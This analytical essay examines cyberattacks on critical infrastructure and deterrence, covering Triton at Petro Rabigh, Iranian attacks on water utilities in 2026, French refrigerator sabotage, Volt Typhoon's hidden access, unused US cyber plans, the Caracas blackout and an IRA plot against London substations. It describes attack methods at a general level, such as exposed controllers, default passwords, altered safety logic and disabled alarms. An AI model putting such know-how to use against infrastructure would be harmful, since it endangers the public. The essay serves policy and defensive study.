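An attack fails by design if it would fail even after the attackers corrected their mistakes, and by luck otherwise. The shutdowns at Petro Rabigh were partly due to design and partly due to luck. The safety system was designed so that a fault in it would stop the plant instead of leaving it unprotected. But the hackers' own bugs caused the fault, and prosecutors allege that they had built Triton to let the plant run unsafely while everything appeared normal. A version without those bugs might have passed the check.

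Other protection would have remained. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* points out that mechanical safety devices, which hackers cannot reprogram, limit the damage anyone can do through a controller. A relief valve that opens under pressure is one such device. A disaster would also have needed a dangerous condition to arise. It is not publicly known how well the mechanical devices at Petro Rabigh would have contained such a condition.

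The system stopped the plant safely both times the malware disturbed it, which favours design as the explanation. This is weak evidence, though, because the same hackers caused both shutdowns with versions of the same program, and they were improving it. The June version failed within minutes on one controller, while the August version lasted for hours and reached six. After August, the hackers broke into a file server to find out how the plant had responded.

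A simple model shows what repeated attempts do to this kind of protection. Suppose that each new version of the malware has a chance *p* of working without triggering a shutdown. After each shutdown, the plant has a chance *d* of discovering the hackers and removing them for good. If the hackers keep trying until one of these things happens, the chance that they get a working version first is

**p / (p + (1 − p) × d)**

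If *p* is 20 percent, an invented value, the hackers succeed 20 percent of the time when the plant always finds them after a shutdown, 33 percent when it finds them half the time, and 71 percent when it finds them one time in ten. The automatic shutdown works equally well in all three cases. Success here means only getting a working version into the safety system, not causing an explosion. The model probably underestimates the hackers' chances, because it holds *p* constant although attackers learn from their failures.

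The shutdowns therefore gave Petro Rabigh two chances to find the hackers, and the staff's response mattered as much as the equipment. They missed the first chance but took the second. If the August version had also stopped just one controller, the engineers might have blamed another mechanical fault.

In June 2018, Schneider Electric released a version of the controller that fixed the flaw Triton had used. Nearly four years later, the FBI warned that older versions were still in use and that hackers could design a similar attack on other manufacturers' safety systems. It advised plants to keep safety systems on isolated networks and to set an alarm for any controller whose key is in the "program" position. According to E&E News, the hackers could overwrite only controllers with the key in that position. Turning the keys back would have cost nothing and, unlike the check that caught Triton,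 would not have depended on the hackers making a mistake.

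## Attacks on American water utilities during the 2026 war with Iran

The hackers at Petro Rabigh may have been preparing for a crisis between Russia and Saudi Arabia that had not happened. Iran faced a crisis of its own when the United States and Israel went to war against it on 28 February 2026. In late July, hackers locked staff at dozens of American water utilities out of their controllers, and officials suspected Iran.

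The war is an imperfect test of the idea that deterrence keeps such systems safe. A state that is already being bombed has less to fear from retaliation, so if fear had been holding Iran back, its attacks should have become more frequent and more harmful after February. They did, but the worst known effects on American water supplies were lost pressure, some flooding and boil-water notices.

### From defaced screens to altered safety logic

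Iran's best-known industrial hackers call themselves CyberAv3ngers. US agencies tie them to the cyber command of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The group had attacked American utilities before the war. From November 2023 it broke into at least 75 devices, including PLCs at the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, where it left anti-Israel messages on the screens. CISA's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023) explained that the devices were reachable from the internet and had default passwords.

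The wartime attacks went further than earlier ones. The FBI, CISA and other US agencies described them in a joint warning on 7 April 2026, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Since at least March, hackers had been using the manufacturers' programming software to connect to internet-facing PLCs at local governments, water systems and energy companies. They copied the project files, which hold the program a controller runs, then altered or deleted parts of them and falsified the readings on operators' screens. The agencies blamed a group affiliated with Iran and thought the recent escalation was probably a response to the war. A few victims suffered disruption and financial loss, but the agencies did not say what equipment stopped or how the victims restored it.

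In a more worrying update on 22 July, the agencies reported that at one victim, the hackers had loaded a program that let the controller keep doing its normal job but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. They also reported that changes to project files had disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so that equipment could become unsafe without the operators knowing. Triton was meant to do something similar at Petro Rabigh, but the Iranian group used commercial software on ordinary controllers instead of specialised malware. The agencies reported no physical damage from these changes.

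### The July lockouts

On 26 and 27 July, four days after the update, hackers disrupted more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. A Register article that SoylentNews (2026) reprinted describes the effects town by town. Braham had limited reserves and asked residents not to water their lawns, but fixed the problem the same day. Maple Plain declared a state of emergency to coordinate resources more freely, but did not ask anyone to use less water. Plymouth and South St. Paul also reported trouble but did not restrict use. According to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026), one treatment plant went offline for a few hours.

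The hackers used a simpler method than in the spring. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), an alert of 30 July, explains that they changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, so the utilities could no longer monitor the controllers or send them commands. Some connected equipment stopped working, and at least one organisation also found altered programs at several of its sites. CISA (2026) reported the same day that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

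Accounts of the scale differ mainly because they come from different dates. The FBI said utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to it since 27 July, which Engadget misreported as seven utilities. A week later, unnamed sources told CBS News that at least a dozen states had reported attacks (*At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*). Nikita Shah's CSIS commentary, *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, says the attacks affected at least 100 municipalities. The later figures are plausible for a growing campaign, but no official count confirms them.

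The disagreement about flooding is harder to explain by dates. Shah writes that manual overrides and backup water prevented severe effects "such as flooding or contamination of water supplies", but the FBI alert lists flooding and loss of pressure among the effects that utilities reported. The FBI is closer to the victims, so some flooding probably occurred. However, the FBI did not give locations or depths, or say whether the water came from a storage tank or a sewer. Shah may therefore still be right that nothing severe happened.

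When water pipes lose pressure, untreated groundwater can seep into them, according to the FBI and EPA. This is a reason to boil water even if nobody has found contamination. Neither the FBI nor CISA reported any contamination in July. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* credits utility staff with preventing major risks to public health by quickly isolating the affected systems.

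### How firm the link to Iran is

In the April advisory, the agencies blamed Iranian-affiliated hackers for the campaign, but the FBI alert on the July lockouts named no culprit. Engadget's *Cyberattacks hit water facilities in seven states across the US* (2026) describes a memo in which Minnesota's intelligence-sharing centre said it thought the attacks there matched the Iranian campaign. Researchers at the security company Tenable suspected CyberAv3ngers. President Trump blamed Democratic officials in Minnesota, and the governor denied the accusation.

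In August CyberAv3ngers and another group, APT IRAN, claimed responsibility for the Minnesota attack. Their claim is weaker evidence than a confession normally is, because in its first two years CyberAv3ngers claimed attacks on Israel that researchers later found it had made up. The July hackers also attacked older Rockwell controllers that the April advisory does not list among the targets, and mostly locked staff out instead of rewriting safety functions. One group could easily have done both, but the attribution of the spring attacks doesn't establish who carried out the summer ones.

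Iran was likely responsible for the July lockouts, and the evidence for this had grown stronger by the end of November, but the US government has not publicly confirmed it. Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary, told Congress in written testimony that Iranian state groups and pro-Iranian criminals had targeted American infrastructure since the war began. Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems* lists water among the sectors he named. As reported, he did not formally attribute the July wave. On 30 November the security company Palo Alto Networks published Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), which attributes a sustained campaign against American and British water and energy organisations to CyberAv3ngers.

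### A British power station and French refrigerators

A small British power station also stopped working in July. Michael Shanks, an energy minister, confirmed that a cyber incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator", according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026). The Telegraph's sources said that the station was offline for four days and that the hackers were linked to Iran. One source, from the government, called the site "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity", according to Ynetnews' *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days*.

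According to ITPro's *Iran power plant closure is a warning to all businesses*, the government hasn't disclosed whether the hackers reached the controls or the staff disconnected the plant as a precaution. If the hackers stopped the generator themselves, they operated a destructive lever, though a small one; otherwise, the four-day shutdown shows how cautious the owner was.

The attack on French refrigeration did more visible damage. Overnight on 11 October, hackers raised the temperatures of commercial fridges and freezers, mostly in supermarkets. The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks* cites a French government report of 700 targeted sites and at least 15 fires. Some temperatures rose above 50°C, and TechRadar's *France accuses Iran of supermarket freezer hacking* reports food losses in the tens of millions of euros. The company behind many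 of the units said several were obsolete or ran outdated software.

A second wave in November hit more than 100 establishments across Europe and refrigerators used by French blood banks. Staff quickly noticed the rising temperatures and moved some of the blood to other units. It is unclear whether the same hackers carried out that month's attacks on supermarkets in Sweden, Belgium and Ireland, according to Cotidianul's *Franța acuză Iranul pentru atacul asupra frigiderelor din supermarketurile franceze*.

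On 9 November France formally blamed Shahid Kaveh, an IRGC unit, for the October attack and named three men. US agencies list Shahid Kaveh Group as another name for CyberAv3ngers, while French officials describe CyberAv3ngers as one of the unit's fronts. France based its conclusion on the servers the hackers used, similarities to the unit's earlier intrusions and traces of Farsi. This evidence makes the attribution firmer than that for the American lockouts, though outsiders cannot fully check it and Iran routinely denies such operations.

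| Incident in 2026 | Physical effect | What limited the harm | Standing of the Iranian link |
|---|---|---|---|
| American PLCs, from March | Some disruption, details unpublished | Unclear | US agencies blame an Iranian-affiliated group |
| American water systems, July | Lost pressure, some flooding | Manual operation, backup water | Suspected, no formal US attribution |
| British generator, July | Reportedly offline for four days | Small share of the grid's capacity | Rests on press sources |
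| French refrigeration, October | Spoiled food, at least 15 fires | Little at night in closed shops | France formally blames the IRGC |
| French blood storage, November | Temperatures rose | Early detection, other cold stores | No formal attribution reported |

### Opportunism or a more dangerous phase

Shah argues that the water attacks were opportunism, not escalation. The hackers took whatever was easy to reach, because quick operations are more useful in a war than tailored ones that can take years. Iran exerted pressure mainly through its hold on the Strait of Hormuz, and hacking served mostly to frighten Americans and make Iran look more powerful than it was. In their statement, the hackers presented the attacks as revenge and as a warning to back down. Shah also doubts that Iran's leaders ordered the attacks. American strikes had killed senior figures and damaged communications, so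 middle-ranking officers may have acted on their own, or one faction may have wanted to spoil the negotiations with Washington.

Her claim that the attacks were not well planned is the easiest to dispute. *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (IntelFusions, 2026) reports Unit 42's finding that the group had spent 18 months building a rotating fleet of rented servers equipped with commercial engineering software. Musheno (2026), another CSIS analyst, describes the attacks as "months in the making" in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*.

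The two descriptions are compatible if the group prepared its tools carefully but then attacked whichever victims were easiest to reach. Shah says that the hackers used access dating back to January 2025. The US advisory traces some of their internet addresses to that month, but this only shows when the hackers were using those servers. It doesn't show that they were already inside any utility. This matters because hidden access to chosen targets would suggest a planned campaign of sabotage, while servers can support either planned or opportunistic attacks.

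The evidence for a more dangerous phase comes mostly from what the hackers changed. NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, describes a move from stealing data towards controlling physical equipment. It counts the breaches of two energy tankers bound for Texas as part of that move, though nobody has publicly proved that Iran was responsible for them. The altered safety functions are better evidence. Disabling an alarm is an odd choice for a hacker who only wants publicity because, unlike a defaced screen, it goes unnoticed until something goes wrong.

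Shah's explanation fits the July lockouts well, because they were crude and widespread, and a utility learns at once that it has lost its controller. It fits the refrigerator attacks less well. The first ruined food in hundreds of supermarkets, which attracts attention, but it also started fires, and its successor put blood supplies at risk. Both attacks were easy, which suggests that an opportunist can do serious damage if the equipment he happens to reach is dangerous enough.

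### Weak barriers and working buffers

The hackers got in where American utilities' defenses were poor. Controllers were reachable from the internet, and some had default passwords or none. CISA noted that the entry points included mobile-data modems that contractors or staff had installed without always recording them, so even a careful utility might not know it was exposed. The FBI added that contractors had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, which let hackers reuse a method that had worked on one of them. In August US agencies warned that hackers were also using AI-assisted scripts to look for exposed Siemens controllers, according to Wastewater Digest's *Federal agencies warn of active cyber threat to Siemens PLCs*.

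CISA had warned of the same weakness in 2023, and the agencies repeated the warning in April and July. The United States has about 152,000 public water systems, which often lack defences against hackers, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. Many are small, and a town with only a few people to run its pumps is unlikely to employ someone to secure its network.

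The victims are not a representative sample, however, because hackers who search the internet for exposed controllers find only the utilities that have them. A hundred municipalities are also a tiny fraction of the country's water systems. The attacks show that many levers have almost no protection, but not that this is typical. Nobody has published how many utilities the hackers tried and failed to enter.

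Water kept flowing because staff who had lost their controllers operated equipment by hand while towns drew on stored water. The FBI found that the harm at each site depended partly on whether the utility could switch to manual operation, and partly on whether the controller ran equipment or only monitored it. This is unusually direct evidence that such buffers limit harm, since the hackers used much the same method on utilities that suffered quite different effects.

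Manual operation depends on staff knowing that something is wrong. The July attacks did not test this weakness, because staff notice a changed password immediately. The spring attackers had falsified readings and disabled alarms, which could leave staff trusting a controller that was no longer safe. A small utility may also not have enough staff to run its system by hand for weeks. The French shops had no human safeguard at night, because nobody was there to notice the heat and turn the equipment off.

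The small size of the utilities also limited the harm. An attacker must break into many of them to affect as many people as one failure in a large city would. Small size offers less protection when utilities share contractors and passwords, because each additional break-in takes less effort.

### What the war says about deterrence

The attacks became bolder after February 2026, as we would expect if deterrence had been restraining Iran. But the war gave Iran a stronger motive as well as less to fear, and either change could explain the increase. Deterrence also hadn't prevented smaller attacks in peacetime. VPN Central's *Iran-linked CyberAv3ngers targets water utilities and industrial controllers across the US* (2026) reports that the US Treasury sanctioned six officials of the IRGC's cyber command in February 2024 and the State Department offered up to $10 million for information, but the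 activity continued.

The absence of a catastrophe is harder to interpret. Iran still had something to lose, because the United States could bomb more targets and the negotiations could collapse. If the attacks were a warning, as CyberAv3ngers claimed, the hackers also had a reason to hold back, since a warning has little force once the sender has done its worst. Alternatively, they may have been unable to do more. According to Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), Mullin described past Iranian attacks as localised and causing "minimal damage to poorly protected" industrial sites, but warned that weak systems could still have devastating consequences.

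Most of the July lockouts probably don't count as serious attempts to cause mass harm, because locking staff out of a pump controller is a poor way to do it. They therefore provide little evidence about how often attacks meant to cause a disaster succeed. They do suggest that the threat of retaliation is a weak deterrent against small attacks. It is hard to prove who was responsible, and a government may prefer not to name a culprit while it is negotiating. A government would find it much harder to stay silent about a mass poisoning, so Iran could have ignored the threat of retaliation in July and still been deterred by it from a larger attack.

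## Chinese access to American utilities that has not been used

China has had hidden access to American utilities for years in peacetime, and no public account describes it cutting off anyone's power or water. Iran, by contrast, attacked American water utilities during a war. US agencies believe that the Chinese hackers, a state-sponsored group called Volt Typhoon, are preparing for a conflict, most likely over Taiwan. If so, China may be showing restraint on a large scale. Alternatively, the hackers may have entered many networks without gaining the ability to do much harm.

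### What Volt Typhoon did

Microsoft and the governments of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand exposed the group in May 2023. Its break-ins on the American mainland and Guam began in mid-2021, according to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026). Guam, a US island in the Pacific with a large military base, would matter in any war over Taiwan. Microsoft had medium confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

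By February 2024 American officials were more certain. In *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) confirmed break-ins at several communications, energy, transport and water organisations. They had "high confidence" that the hackers were positioning themselves to disrupt equipment later. The hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

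The intruders stayed in the networks so long partly because they rarely used malware. They typically got in through flaws in firewalls and similar devices, stole administrators' passwords, and then worked with the tools already on the victim's computers, so that they looked like staff. In some cases they may have avoided logging in outside working hours. Once they had the passwords, they did very little except look around and return for new ones. They probably copied one victim's account database from three servers over four years.

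The conclusion that this was preparation for sabotage is inferred from the hackers' behaviour. CISA and its partners argued that the choice of targets did not fit ordinary espionage. At one victim, the hackers collected diagrams and documents about control systems, relays and switchgear, which are more useful for interfering with a grid than for learning a government's secrets. At a water utility, they spent nine months moving between servers and reached one next to the operational technology (OT) that held saved connection details for treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation.

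In *Written Testimony of Patrick C. Miller* (2025), Miller told a US government commission that Chinese hackers were inside the operational technology of a small utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, for more than 300 days and collected data that could help a later attack. They disrupted nothing, and the utility learned of them only when the FBI called.

China denies any involvement. But Miller cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese officials acknowledged their country's role at a secret meeting.

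### Whether the hackers are still there

American officials have given different answers. TechRadar's *NSA says Volt Typhoon was ‘not successful’ at persisting in critical infrastructure* quotes NSA official Kristina Walter as saying in July 2025 that the hackers had "really failed". She said they had wanted to stay hidden for a very long time, but the government and private companies found them and learned how to look for them.

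The security company Dragos, which has investigated several of the break-ins, disagreed in its annual report of February 2026. According to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*, Dragos found that Volt Typhoon kept attacking American utilities through 2025. A second group broke into organisations and then handed the access to Volt Typhoon. Robert Lee, Dragos's chief executive, said there were compromised sites in the United States and other NATO countries that "we will never find". He thinks several of the largest electricity companies can detect and remove the hackers, but many water utilities never will.

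Dragos sells this kind of detection and the NSA was defending its own work, so each had a reason to favor its own answer. The two claims also conflict less than they seem to, because exposing the campaign ended its secrecy but did not remove the hackers from networks that nobody had searched.

Evidence from October 2026 favours Dragos's view. Researchers at the telecommunications company Lumen described a network they call Silent Train, made up of hijacked routers and business equipment that Volt Typhoon uses to hide its connections. The FBI had disrupted an earlier network in December 2023. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026) reports that the hackers had begun building the replacement before then and used it more heavily afterwards. The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train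 network* (2026) reports that the hackers can assemble a new chain of hijacked devices in under two minutes.

The number of utilities involved is much less certain. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) refers to hundreds of critical infrastructure networks. But the hundreds of victims that Lumen notified also include universities, defence contractors and IT firms, and The Vanguard USA relays a report that most targets were government bodies, defence contractors and universities with defence ties. Access to those would be useful for spying alone. Some utilities were certainly among the victims, and *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who said that Energy Department sites were also affected.

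### From access to a physical effect

An intruder in a utility's office network can read email, but blacking out a city for a week also requires reaching the control systems, learning how the equipment behaves, making it do something harmful, and keeping the staff from restoring power.

| Stage | Public evidence about Volt Typhoon |
|---|---|
| Entering the office network | Confirmed at many organisations |
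| Stealing administrators' passwords | Confirmed, sometimes repeatedly at one victim |
| Reaching control systems | Confirmed at a few sites, with more reported in 2025 |
| Learning how the equipment works | Theft of diagrams, sensor readings and operating data |
| Causing a chosen physical effect | No known attempt |
| Making the effect last | No known attempt |

Most of what the agencies confirmed in 2024 belongs in the first two rows. They had mainly seen break-ins to office networks. In one confirmed case, the hackers had moved into one control system and could have moved to a second. Since then the hackers seem to have gone deeper. Lee told reporters that in 2025 they were "getting inside the control loop", the system that runs a utility's industrial process, according to an article that SoylentNews reprinted. In October 2026 Chris Butera of CISA said hackers tied to Beijing were embedding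 themselves in infrastructure, including operational technology, to disrupt it "at a future time of their choosing", as ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat* (2026) reports.

The tasks in the last two rows are difficult even for practised attackers. In Ukraine, Sandworm spent fourteen months learning to operate control systems it had already reached, and the blackout it caused lasted six hours. Volt Typhoon has been in some networks for longer than that, but nobody outside China knows how much of that time it has spent preparing an attack.

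In July 2026, suspected Iranian hackers locked staff out of controllers at dozens of American water utilities. Their methods were cruder than China's, so China could surely do as much where it has reached the controls, and it has probably chosen not to. It is less clear why China hasn't caused a long blackout across several regions, or enough disruption to delay the American military. It may be holding back, unable to do it, or both.

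If the agencies are right that the access is for a war, the hackers would behave the same way until the war came whether or not they could cause a disaster, so waiting longer will not show whether they can. No one has made a serious attempt, so the case also adds nothing to what is known about how often such attempts succeed.

### Reasons for China to wait

The most obvious reason is fear of American retaliation. In *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Hurel and Mott (2025) describe deterrence in cyberspace as changing an adversary's judgement of whether an attack is worthwhile. A defender can do this by threatening reprisals, or by making an attack harder and more likely to fail. The second method is usually called deterrence by denial, and it overlaps with what barriers do. A threat of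 reprisal needs what theorists call the three Cs: the defender must have the *capability* to carry it out, the adversary must find it *credible*, and the defender must have *communicated* what would trigger it.

For the worst attacks, the American threat meets these conditions fairly well. The United States has repeatedly said that it may respond with force to a cyberattack that amounts to an armed attack, and it has the means to do so. *Cyber Redlines and China* (Vish, 2026), an opinion piece from the Institute for Security and Technology, credits such threats with largely deterring states from the kind of damage that ransomware gangs do when they shut down hospitals.

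China also sells a great deal to the United States, and an attack that damaged the American economy could reduce those sales. The political scientist Joseph Nye called this sort of restraint "entanglement", meaning that an attack would hurt the attacker through the ties between the two countries even if the victim never retaliated. The United States could also use trade as punishment, and Vish suggests blocking more Chinese imports under an existing law on forced labour. But Miller estimates that 10 to 15 percent of the high-voltage transformers in use in the United States came from China, and a government that needed replacements after an attack might hesitate to cut off the supplier.

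A third reason involves no fear at all. Hidden access is usually good for one large attack, because the victim then searches its network and closes the way in. Using it early means not having it in a war. A simple comparison shows how this works alongside deterrence. Suppose that an attack today would be worth *N* to the attacker and would bring retaliation costing *R*, while the same attack in a war would be worth *W*. Let *p* be the chance that a war comes while the access still works, and let *W* already allow for any extra retaliation in wartime. The attacker gains by striking now only if

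**N − R > p × W**

Suppose, using invented values, that *N* is 2, *R* is 5, *W* is 10 and *p* is 40 percent. Striking now is worth −3 and waiting is worth 4, so the attacker waits. Without retaliation, striking now would be worth 2, and the attacker would still wait. If defenders are closing in and *p* drops to 10 percent, waiting is worth only 1, and only fear of retaliation prevents the attack.

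So a state can leave its access unused for years without being deterred. The comparison also has an awkward implication for defenders, because finding some of the hackers' footholds gives them a reason to use the rest sooner. In practice that pressure is probably weak for Volt Typhoon, which has shown that it can get back in. (Whether an AI would have any of these reasons to wait is a separate question.)

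Finally, the access may be useful to China because Americans know about it. A president deciding whether to defend Taiwan would have to consider the risk of power outages at home. On this view, China is the one deterring the United States, and this works only if the United States believes the threat, whether or not the hackers could carry it out.

### Doubts about deterrence

Hurel and Mott write that it remains unclear whether deterrence has meaningfully reduced the frequency, scale or severity of attacks on infrastructure. This is partly because nobody can observe the attacks that a threat prevented, and a fall in known attacks can have other causes. The security company Trellix, for example, detected 41.4 percent less Chinese state hacking between April and September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Nation-State Threat Activity Falls Sharply in Q2 and Q3 2026* (2026) reports the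 company's warning that the hackers may have changed targets or become harder to detect.

Some scholars doubt that deterrence theory applies to hacking at all. The theory grew out of nuclear strategy, and a state can show its enemies a missile, but it cannot show them a software flaw without giving them the chance to fix it. Attackers can also be hard to identify, as they were after the attacks on American water utilities, and governments do not agree on when a cyberattack counts as a use of force. These objections are stronger for threats to retaliate by hacking than for threats of sanctions or bombing, and stronger for small intrusions than for a national blackout.

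Deterrence has failed to keep Volt Typhoon out of American utilities. The United States exposed the group, disrupted its network of routers and warned about it in public for three years, but the hackers built a better network. Vish argues that threats have deterred the gravest attacks but not less serious activity. She wants Washington to treat even presence in a system with no espionage value as unacceptable, and to punish it every time.

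Her own example shows how hard that is, because a government has many disputes with a large rival and can use a given sanction in only one of them. In 2021 President Biden warned Russia of countermeasures if it kept sheltering ransomware gangs. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the US government needed its means of pressure for the war, and it never carried out the threat. By 2023 ransomware attacks on American infrastructure had surged again.

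The claim that deterrence prevents the most destructive attacks is harder to test. The evidence for it is that no catastrophic attack has happened, but that would also be true if adversaries saw value in waiting or lacked the ability. The claim is still the most plausible part of the theory, because the threat of retaliation is clearest for such attacks and the attacker has the most to lose.

### Two American plans that stayed unused

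The United States has also held back, and its reasons are better documented. In 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, the Pentagon and American intelligence agencies planned a cyberattack on the country's financial system. John Markoff and Thom Shanker reported in The New York Times in 2009 that it would have frozen billions of dollars in Saddam Hussein's accounts, leaving him unable to pay his troops or buy supplies. A senior official who had worked at the Pentagon told them, "We knew we could pull it off." The Bush administration never approved the plan. Officials feared the damage would spread through Middle Eastern banks to Europe and perhaps the United States.

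The United States held back out of self-interest, because it could not be sure of confining the damage, which might have reached its own economy. Fear of Iraqi retaliation did little to deter it, since it was about to invade the country anyway. The attack was never tried, so the official's confidence is not evidence that it would have worked.

The second plan, Nitro Zeus, was for use if the Obama administration's diplomacy over Iran's nuclear programme failed and war began. In 2016 David Sanger and Mark Mazzetti reported in the same newspaper that it would have disabled Iran's air defences, communications and important parts of its power grid. Thousands of people worked on it at its height, and the United States placed hidden software in Iranian networks in preparation. The government shelved the plan after Iran and six other countries reached a nuclear agreement in 2015.

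Nitro Zeus closely resembles what American agencies accuse Volt Typhoon of doing. In Nitro Zeus, a state spent years gaining access to another country's grid for use in a particular war, and did not use it because the war did not come. Moral scruples or fear may have played a part, but the absence of war is enough to explain the outcome. Nitro Zeus shows that a large state does prepare in this way, which makes the agencies' reading of Volt Typhoon more believable. It also shows that such preparation can end without an attack.

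### The Caracas blackout, 3 January 2026

American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, in a night raid on Caracas on 3 January 2026. Parts of the city lost power. President Trump said that "the lights of Caracas were largely turned off due to a certain expertise" that the United States had. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, and Space Command had helped by "layering different effects". Neither man said outright that hackers had cut the power.

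Unnamed officials told The New York Times that American hackers turned off the electricity in Caracas, were able to restore it within minutes, and interfered with air defence radar, according to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*. Some neighbourhoods near the military base where troops seized Maduro had no power for up to 36 hours.

Specialists who spoke to Axios thought the outage looked like the work of hackers. It affected only the areas where the operation took place, and videos showed the lights going off at once, without the flicker of an ordinary failure. Power returned at several substations within two hours. Gary Barlet, a former US Air Force cyber officer, argued in Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* that bombed equipment would have taken longer to restore.

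But somebody had attacked substations with ordinary weapons. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (2026) describes videos and photographs of at least three seriously damaged substations, with large bullet holes, wrecked equipment and leaking oil. The monitoring group Airwars confirmed the locations. Grid and military experts who reviewed the footage concluded that this damage alone could have caused the outages. One of them asked why attackers who planned to shoot at the substations would also need hackers.

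The length of the outages doesn't settle whether hacking or physical damage caused them. Barlet thought the return of power within two hours pointed to hacking. A Venezuelan engineer's team found that outages in the affected areas lasted a couple of hours. Experts told CyberScoop that this fitted physical damage, and that an outage caused only by a cyberattack would have ended within minutes. Grid operators can sometimes route power around a broken substation, so a two-hour outage could have either cause. The 36-hour outage near the base is easier to explain by bullet damage than by hacking.

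Something other than a cyberattack may have caused the Venezuelan power outage. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* (2026) mentions graphite bombs, which short-circuit electrical equipment. A former White House official told Axios that spies or Venezuelan accomplices could have flipped switches by hand. By February, neither the Pentagon nor Cyber Command had publicly confirmed a cyberattack on the grid, and the state power company may not have the data to establish what happened.

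Physical damage is the best-documented cause of the outages. Hackers may well have also caused brief outages, perhaps to confuse the defenders before the shooting started, but the evidence for this comes from anonymous sources in a government that had reason to advertise its skill. Trump's description of a largely dark city is also doubtful, since local accounts describe outages in limited areas.

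### Use without fear of retaliation

The Caracas blackout is weak evidence about what hackers can do to a power grid, but it is better evidence about restraint, because for that question it doesn't matter whether the power was cut with software or bullets. The United States very probably cut electricity in a foreign capital when doing so suited a military operation, and Venezuela could do little in return. China would face American retaliation, and it has not used its access to American utilities.

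Deterrence would predict this contrast, but the two cases also differ in other ways. American commanders needed darkness on a particular night, whereas China has had no comparable use for an American blackout. Venezuela's grid was also unusually easy to disrupt. RUSI notes that one dam supplied 70 to 80 percent of the country's electricity, and that most experts attribute a 2019 blackout in at least 18 states to a fire on the lines from that dam. In the comparison above, *R* was low in Caracas, but *N* was also high, and the United States had no later war to save the access for.

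Having little reason to fear retaliation did not lead the United States to cause a catastrophe in Venezuela either. It wanted to capture Maduro and then wanted the country's oil, so a long national blackout would have served no purpose. The United States also had little to fear from Iraq, but it chose not to carry out its plan against Iraq's banks because it could not contain the damage. Removing the threat of retaliation seems to make limited attacks more likely, but it does not give a state a motive for mass harm.

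A war over Taiwan would test whether China keeps leaving its access unused. Trade with the United States would probably have collapsed, and this is the situation the hidden access was meant for. China would still have some reason to fear using it, because the United States could escalate further and has nuclear weapons. Small utilities that serve military bases would be likely early targets. Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior US energy official, told McDonnell (2026), in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, that some of them have a single person working on IT. How long the power stayed off would depend on how well the hackers had prepared and how quickly staff could work by hand. China's failure to use its access so far is very little evidence about either.

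## The IRA's plan for London's electricity and al-Qaeda's use of airliners

State hackers have spent months or years breaking into the computers that control substations, but a group with explosives can attack the equipment directly. In July 1996 the Provisional IRA, which fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland, was about a week away from doing so around London when police and MI5, Britain's domestic security service, arrested the team. Five years later al-Qaeda used an existing lever to greater effect than any other terrorist group has, hijacking four airliners and flying three of them into buildings, which killed almost 3,000 people.

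### Six substations around London

The IRA's targets were six substations that fed London and the south-east from the national grid. The Independent's *How IRA plotted to switch off London* reports that prosecutors argued almost all of the London area's electricity passed through them, and that the bombs would have blacked out millions of homes and businesses for months. The team apparently meant to strike early on Monday 22 July, when commuters would have been heading into a city without traffic lights. Police thought deaths would have been inevitable (Streeter and Boggan, 1997, *IRA team who planned terror blitz on capital given 35 years*).

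The team had prepared thoroughly. Some of its false identity papers were up to two years old, which suggests that the work began during an IRA ceasefire. It had £24,000 in cash and several safe houses, and it included John Crawley, a former US Marine who had trained in demolition. The team found a map of the grid in a public library reference book and visited at least five of the six sites. John Grieve, then head of Scotland Yard's anti-terrorist branch, calls them "the A team" in the BBC's *Spotlight reveals IRA plan to hit south east England's power supply*.

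Police and MI5 watched and eavesdropped on them for ten days. In the early hours of 15 July, officers raided the team's houses and found 37 timing devices in a basement. They searched 7,000 lock-up garages but never found explosives. A year later a jury convicted six men of conspiring to cause explosions, and the judge sentenced each to 35 years. The jury cleared two others, one of whom said he had been forced to help without knowing the aim, according to The Irish Times' *UK judge jails six men for IRA plot to bomb power stations*.

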